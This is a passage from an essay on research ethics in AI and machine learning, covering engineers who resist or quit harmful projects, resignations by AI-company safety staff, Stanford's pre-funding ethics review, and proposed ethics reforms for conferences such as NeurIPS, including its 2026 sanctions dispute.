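Others resisted quietly, for example by deliberately doing poor work on a program designed to evade spam filters. Widder and Nafus report a similar case in which a client wanted software to track garment workers' movements. An engineer who watched the videos saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realized that the system would record their rests as doing nothing. The team gave the project a low priority until the client went away. Quiet resistance protected the engineers' jobs, but it gave their employer no reason to refuse similar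 clients in the future.

Lack of power is often a sound excuse. An engineer on a US work visa who loses a job may have to find another quickly or leave the country. One interviewee could afford to leave his job partly because he had received life insurance money after his father's death. It would be unfair to expect the same sacrifice from both. But being unable to stop a project doesn't excuse engineers from mentioning the problem when that is safe, or from asking for other work if their company allows it.

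Engineers also have more power when they act together. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on AI for military drones, and the project stopped. Orr and Davis call this an anomaly. Only two people in the study by Widder and colleagues mentioned unions, and one of them had tried to organize alone.

A more recent survey also suggests that engineers often recognize harm and carry on. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes research by scholars at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, based on a 2024 survey of 421 software developers. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. IT Brew adds that most would deliberately ignore the problem if put in a compromising position. The survey covered software developers in general, so AI researchers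 might answer differently.

### It will happen anyway

The volunteers who made deepfake software believed others would develop it if they stopped. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists a broader version of this belief, that AI is inevitable or beyond meaningful human control, among the conditions that prevent anyone from being held accountable.

Engineers who predict that the work will continue without them are sometimes right. One survey respondent turned down a contract on ethical grounds, and the company hired someone else. He thought afterwards that it might have been better to accept the contract and do the work badly. Palantir's chief executive said he had lost some of his favourite employees over the company's work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, but the contract continued.

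At other times the prediction is wrong. One engineer who left a lending project was its only competent software developer and doubted that the company could have finished without him. Another heard that his client had cancelled a project after he quit. People who say they are replaceable should therefore check whether this is true, especially if they have rare skills or the project is already in trouble.

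If an engineer correctly predicts that someone else will do the work, refusing would not prevent the harm. That matters a great deal to someone who would lose their home by refusing, but it does not follow that taking part is acceptable. The prediction also becomes self-fulfilling when everybody relies on it, which is another case of the problem of many hands. Even if refusing only delays a technology, the delay can be valuable because it gives legislators time to act before the technology is widespread.

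### Leaving an AI company, or staying

Resignation was usually a last resort for the engineers whom Widder and colleagues studied. In the autumn of 2026 it became a public issue at the companies building the most advanced AI models. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger then rose sharply.

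By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*). On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay urging safety-minded staff to quit, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

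Coxon and Robinson used none of the five excuses. Many of their colleagues could not easily claim distance or ignorance, since they work on the models themselves and their employers' leaders discuss the risks. Money is also a weaker excuse for a well-known AI researcher, who can probably find another job, than it was for the BART engineers, though some researchers depend on work visas.

The best argument for staying is that people who leave give up whatever influence they had. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models to be low-risk. Someone who believes both could reasonably want to be inside the company before the dangerous models arrive.

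Safety staff also differ from the developer whose departure probably ended the lending project, because a company can keep training models after they leave, at least for a while. If all of them followed Bengio's advice, the company might lose its internal critics without slowing down.

The argument for staying as an internal critic depends on having some effect. Safety researchers who stay should be able to name something their company delayed, changed or abandoned because of their work. If they can't, their main contribution may be to reassure customers and regulators, and resigning would at least withdraw that reassurance. Researchers who can name something have a good reason to stay for as long as managers keep listening. They could choose in advance which company decision would make them leave, because it is easy to find a reason to wait for the next one.

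## What could machine-learning research adopt from these cases?

Machine-learning conferences examine finished papers, when authors can change a paragraph much more easily than an experiment. Other communities ask their questions earlier, demand narrower evidence or refuse some work outright. Conferences could copy several of these practices.

### Review before the work begins

In 2020 Stanford University began asking some researchers to deal with the social risks of a project before they received the grant money for it. Its Ethics and Society Review covers harm to society, which the boards that protect human subjects leave out. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe the procedure they designed:

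1. **The researchers write a statement.** They send it to the university's AI institute, HAI, with their grant application. In a page or more, they describe risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how they will reduce them.
2. **HAI chooses the projects it wants to fund.** It judges them on merit and passes only these on for ethics review.
3. **At least two professors read each proposal.** One comes from a related field and another from a different one. They rate their concern from one to five, and the whole panel discusses the proposals that worry them most.
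4. **The panel sends comments.** It clears some projects at once and asks other teams to respond. A chair handles the exchange, so the professors can criticize colleagues anonymously.
5. **The panel makes a recommendation.** HAI keeps the final decision and then releases the money.

Researchers must explain how they will reduce the risks because early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely.

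In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six teams seeking large grants and from ten of the 35 seeking small ones, and it supported every project. The panel asked one team developing AI tutors whether the tutors would replace teachers, and the team committed to designing them for classrooms with a teacher present. Another team proposed a sensor for workers' stress, which employers could use to spy on staff. After some discussion, the team promised to explain the system's privacy protections in every paper from the project. That was a weaker commitment, because a company could copy the sensor and leave out the protections.

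The table shows how often researchers named four kinds of risk in the 35 small proposals, and how often the panel raised one they had missed.

| Risk | Named by the researchers | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Misuse by other people | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

In a survey, 58 percent of the researchers said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The sample was small, and Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* page gives a margin of error of 37 to 77 percent for the 58 percent figure. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change they had made, such as rethinking a project on buildings to put privacy first. Another could not act on the panel's comments because the team had already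 collected its data, so even review at the funding stage can come too late.

These answers are more encouraging than the result of the ICLR study, in which only 17 percent of resubmitted papers showed a relevant change in methods or procedures. But the Stanford figure measures something different, because it comes from researchers describing their own behaviour. A few of them had applied for the grant partly because it included ethics review. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and were evaluating their own invention, although they had outsiders conduct the interviews.

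In a letter to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Stanford HAI (2024) reported that by November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers. Bias was a concern in 80 percent of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61 percent. The letter does not include the number of projects that changed, but it describes one team that planned to predict which new chemicals are toxic. While writing their statement, the researchers realized that somebody could use the program to develop poisons. They consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and voluntarily went back to the panel for help.

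Reviewing proposals for societal harms mainly requires expert reviewers' time. Stanford HAI suggested that the NSF ask applicants about harms as well as benefits, and add one or two people to its existing grant panels rather than set up a separate process. This would reach many more academics, but it would not affect research that companies fund themselves.

Conferences could extend early ethics review to researchers without grants. Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to submit their plans for ethics review early in a project if they want to submit the full paper later. NeurIPS would need far more reviewers to do this. If each of its 641 ethics reviewers in 2025 had read five plans, the most it now asks of them, they would have covered about 3,200 of 21,575 submissions. Authors could also finish their experiments before submitting the "plan". A conference could start with studies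 that collect new data about people, since there are fewer of these and early advice can still prevent harm.

### An ethics flag that follows the paper

When a conference rejects a paper, reviewers at the next one usually don't know about any ethics flag. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, because they might learn who wrote the paper. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit, naming the type of concern and stating whether they changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern, while the ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not see the previous review, its scores or the name of the conference. The second conference could disagree with the first.

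Nobody has tested whether asking authors to disclose earlier flags works, so the case for it depends on how often authors now ignore them. Trying it would take only a few lines on a form. NeurIPS already runs randomized experiments on its review process each year, so it could ask a random half of its authors about earlier flags and compare how many in each group had dealt with the concern.

Authors whose papers are mistakenly flagged have good reason to object if the flags are carried forward. In 2021, NeurIPS committees seldom agreed on which papers to flag, so a flag from one careless reviewer could burden a paper for years. Conferences could prevent most such cases by carrying forward only flags that an ethics reviewer has confirmed, which would also deter reviewers from using flags against rivals.

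Another difficulty is that an author who hides a flag will usually get away with it. ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers, so another conference could check those, but NeurIPS and ICML publish them only if the authors agree. Conferences could instead share confirmed flags directly. NeurIPS already reserves the right to give sister conferences the names of people who violate its code of ethics, but sharing the names of people who have broken no rule would need much stricter limits.

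### A required section on a harm that authors can test

The IETF requires a section on security in every RFC and tells authors which attacks to discuss. Machine-learning conferences could similarly replace part of the general question about societal impact with narrower questions that authors can answer by running tests. For a face-recognition method, authors could report the rate of false matches for each group of people and name the groups they did not test and the uses they considered out of scope. For a model trained on personal records, they could try to extract a person's details from it.

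NeurIPS already has parts of such a rule. Under its code, authors should assess how well a dataset represents the people it is meant to cover, and inspect models for bias. If an application could create a security risk, they should recommend or build a protection. But the code does not specify tests, and authors can usually answer "no" on the checklist without having their paper rejected. In a required section, authors would have to report results, which technically trained reviewers are well qualified to judge.

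No machine-learning conference appears to have required authors to test their systems on many kinds of people, so the evidence comes from elsewhere. Internet engineers took years to write good security sections, even with a steering group that could hold up a document until its section was adequate. Conferences would need to give reviewers similar authority. Authors would have to run more experiments, using data from a wide range of people. Google's contractor was trying to collect such data when it targeted homeless people, so a conference that requires the tests should also provide a properly collected dataset.

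Authors might also neglect any harm the test does not measure. As Bernstein and colleagues point out, an authoritarian state can use unbiased face recognition to track down dissidents. A section on false matches might have helped the Atlanta man wrongly arrested on a Louisiana warrant, but it would not help a demonstrator whom the police identify correctly. Conferences would still need ethics reviewers to consider harms of that kind.

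### One ethics body for several conferences

Hantke and colleagues recommend that security conferences set up a common steering body to coordinate their ethics policies and teaching materials, and they have started an open wiki as a first step. They also asked researchers about merging the conferences' separate ethics committees into one. Machine-learning authors face similarly inconsistent rules, since they may submit the same paper to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in turn. A shared committee could keep a confidential record of confirmed flags, so conferences would not have to rely on authors to report them.

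Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, offer some support for a permanent committee. Their report for the Computing Research Association, a North American organization, recommends that each conference have a separate group of ethics reviewers, possibly a standing one, with experts in subjects such as privacy and philosophy. Ordinary reviewers may lack the knowledge or time for this work, and area chairs may have too many papers to take it on. The report also suggests that conferences or professional societies keep a pool of experts whom authors can consult, which could help people at universities with no ethics board.

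A shared body's mistakes could also affect every conference that uses it. Authors who meet an unreasonable committee can now try another conference, and that second chance is valuable because even ethics reviewers sometimes disagree about the same paper. The body should therefore only advise, and a different person should examine a resubmitted paper.

The evidence for a merged committee is thin. Hantke and colleagues told their interviewees to ignore feasibility, and they admit this probably made people more open to new measures. Cranor and colleagues hope that each subfield will develop its own standards, since a survey of patients and a proof about optimization raise different questions. The conferences could agree on procedures and records first and leave detailed guidance to specialists.

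Conferences could make a small improvement, without creating a new body, by publishing the number and general outcomes of their ethics reviews. Cranor and colleagues want professional societies to make this a condition of sponsorship. This would fill gaps such as the missing NeurIPS figure for ethics flags in 2025.

### Refusing some research outright

With a firm exclusion such as the NeurIPS ban on weapons research, authors know before they start whether their work is allowed, and reviewers do not have to weigh a long list of possible effects. But the ban depends on the authors' stated goal, so it is easy to avoid. Nobody appears to have published a count of papers that NeurIPS has refused under it.

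Reviewers can more easily enforce a rule about what a paper contains than one about its purpose or later use. For example, they can tell from a paper's experiments whether it broke the NeurIPS rule against using surveillance to predict race or sexuality. A weapons rule could exclude papers that report tests of selecting or hitting human targets, whatever purpose the authors give. It would still allow a paper on a general method for tracking moving objects, even though an army could later adapt the method.

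Some researchers would object to the ban itself. Like the NixOS contributors who defended Anduril, they may believe democracies need good weapons. A conference can answer that it has no duty to promote every lawful kind of work, but it should then admit it has made a moral judgment. It should also expect some of this research to continue in places where fewer outsiders can examine it.

Excluding a paper also has little effect on who can read it. NeurIPS accepts papers that have already been posted online, so readers may have a paper long before the conference rejects it. NeurIPS claims in its code to "prohibit circulation" of research that facilitates illegal activity, but the organizers control only their own proceedings. Cranor and colleagues write that preprint sites do not provide the same oversight as conferences and journals, and call them a "work in progress" on responsible research.

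### What companies decide for themselves

Companies make some of the most important decisions about AI research without involving conferences. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. According to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026), Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

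Like security researchers' practice of warning a manufacturer before publishing a flaw, the restriction gave defenders time to make repairs. But security researchers have to explain their timing to reviewers, who can reject the paper. Anthropic decided who got the model, for how long and on what evidence, and no program chair could have stopped it from releasing the model to everyone in April. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence afterwards and found a real increase in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

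Some companies have their own ethics review. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists programs at Microsoft Research (established in 2013) and Google DeepMind (2019) among the newer bodies that review research outside the official system. Bernstein and colleagues write that Microsoft's program also considers effects on communities and societies. They suggest that companies could copy Stanford by requiring review before researchers can get something they need, such as permission to hire staff or interns. That could work well at a company whose managers want it, but the same managers can overrule the reviewers or close the program.

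Conferences have some influence over companies, which use them to present research and recruit people. NeurIPS could, for example, require a company that submits a paper about a model to explain who reviewed the model's risks and why the company chose to release or withhold it. If the demands became too heavy, the company could publish on its own website instead, and outsiders might learn less. It is therefore more realistic for conferences to ask for explanations than to control releases, and stopping a dangerous release requires somebody with legal power over the company.

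### Researchers resist a rule at NeurIPS

A dispute in March 2026 showed that participants can also resist a conference. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that on March 23 NeurIPS published a handbook stating that it could not provide services such as peer review to people representing organizations under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a US government search tool. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the tool's database included dozens of Chinese organizations, among them Megvii and CloudWalk, which are known for face recognition.

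According to Reuters reporter Baptista, NeurIPS had previously barred only organizations on a narrower list of "Specially Designated Nationals", which the US Treasury often uses against militants and drug traffickers. Even the press had trouble telling which list the new rule used. Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* describes the new rule's list as the narrower one and says it includes about 873 Chinese organizations.

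The China Computer Federation reacted quickly, calling on Chinese researchers on March 25 to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and not to submit papers. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reports that the China Association for Science and Technology, a government-backed body, said it would no longer accept applications for funding to attend. Some people outside China joined the boycott. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no link to a listed institution, refused to review and called the policy "absurd". The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) adds that others wanted the NeurIPS Foundation to leave US jurisdiction.

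On March 27 the organizers apologized and replaced the link. NeurIPS (2026) said that the foundation and its lawyers had misunderstood each other, and that it had never intended to exclude more people than the law required. Under its *Institutional Eligibility* rule, NeurIPS now refuses submissions only from those on the narrower list and from people it reasonably believes represent or are affiliated with them.

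Researchers had this influence because NeurIPS depends on their papers and unpaid reviewing. Still, if the organizers' explanation is accurate, they gave up nothing they wanted to keep. The boycott probably made them correct the mistake sooner, but it did not remove the part of the rule that US law requires. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born neuroscientist in London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should at least disclose whether it had asked the government for exemptions. Such requests have some chance of success, since in 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries.

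The first version of the rule would have excluded two face-recognition companies because of a government's list, without anyone at NeurIPS judging their research. The Russian maintainers of Linux were also removed because of a government's list. Researchers could use the same pressure against an ethics rule. For example, if enough of them disliked a ban on surveillance research, they could refuse to review until the organizers dropped it. A conference that wants a strict rule to last therefore needs to persuade the people who do its work, preferably before publishing the rule.

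### Objections to a wider scope

Academic freedom is a stronger objection to some of these reforms than to others. Disclosing an earlier flag does not stop anybody from studying a subject, but a panel that can hold back a grant might. Stanford's panel supported all of its first 41 projects, and an unsuccessful applicant could look for money elsewhere. If the NSF applied a similar test to every proposal, applicants would have fewer alternatives, and a reviewer who strongly disliked their subject could do much more damage. A national funder should therefore require written reasons and allow an appeal before it refuses a project for its social effects.

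Reviewers' competence is also a problem, though a mixed panel helps. Stanford's panel included anthropologists, philosophers and doctors as well as computer scientists, but its members disagreed about how harsh to be and whether poor methods were an ethical matter. One medical researcher complained that the panel identified issues but did not help the team decide "whether the positives outweigh the negatives". No academic discipline trains people to make that decision on other people's behalf. The panel also had no members from the communities that a project might affect, as Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge.

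Some critics fear political capture, in which a government, company or faction uses ethics rules for its own ends. The sanctions dispute makes this fear reasonable, since the US government's lists shaped the rule and a Chinese government-backed body helped lead the opposition. US and Chinese officials would also apply the NeurIPS code's human-rights clause very differently. Companies could gain influence too, since the conference's 2026 organizing committee includes people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and Nvidia.

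NeurIPS would still face politics if it left ethics out of review, because it must obey sanctions law either way. Organizers can reduce the danger by writing narrow rules, announcing them before people start work and publishing how often they use them. They should also watch for abuse by individuals. Cranor and colleagues warn that a flag can delay a decision and put some authors at a disadvantage, and they advise conferences to consider the motives of whoever raised the flag.

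Finally, any of these reforms could produce more paperwork and little thought. Researchers at Stanford found a length of about one page reasonable, but nearly all of those interviewed said they had no time for a more burdensome process. Volunteers would have to read whatever authors wrote. Cranor and colleagues say that careful researchers may publish fewer papers, and want universities to consider this in promotion decisions.

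AI makes written statements less useful as evidence of thought. NeurIPS (2026) ran an AI-text detector on the 969 submissions to its position-paper track, and it flagged every passage in 273 of them (28 percent). This does not mean that AI wrote every word, and the papers were not impact statements. But authors who rely on AI for a whole paper are unlikely to write the ethics page themselves. Conferences should therefore ask for less prose and more evidence that reviewers can check, such as test results, the consent form that participants signed or the date the authors warned a manufacturer.
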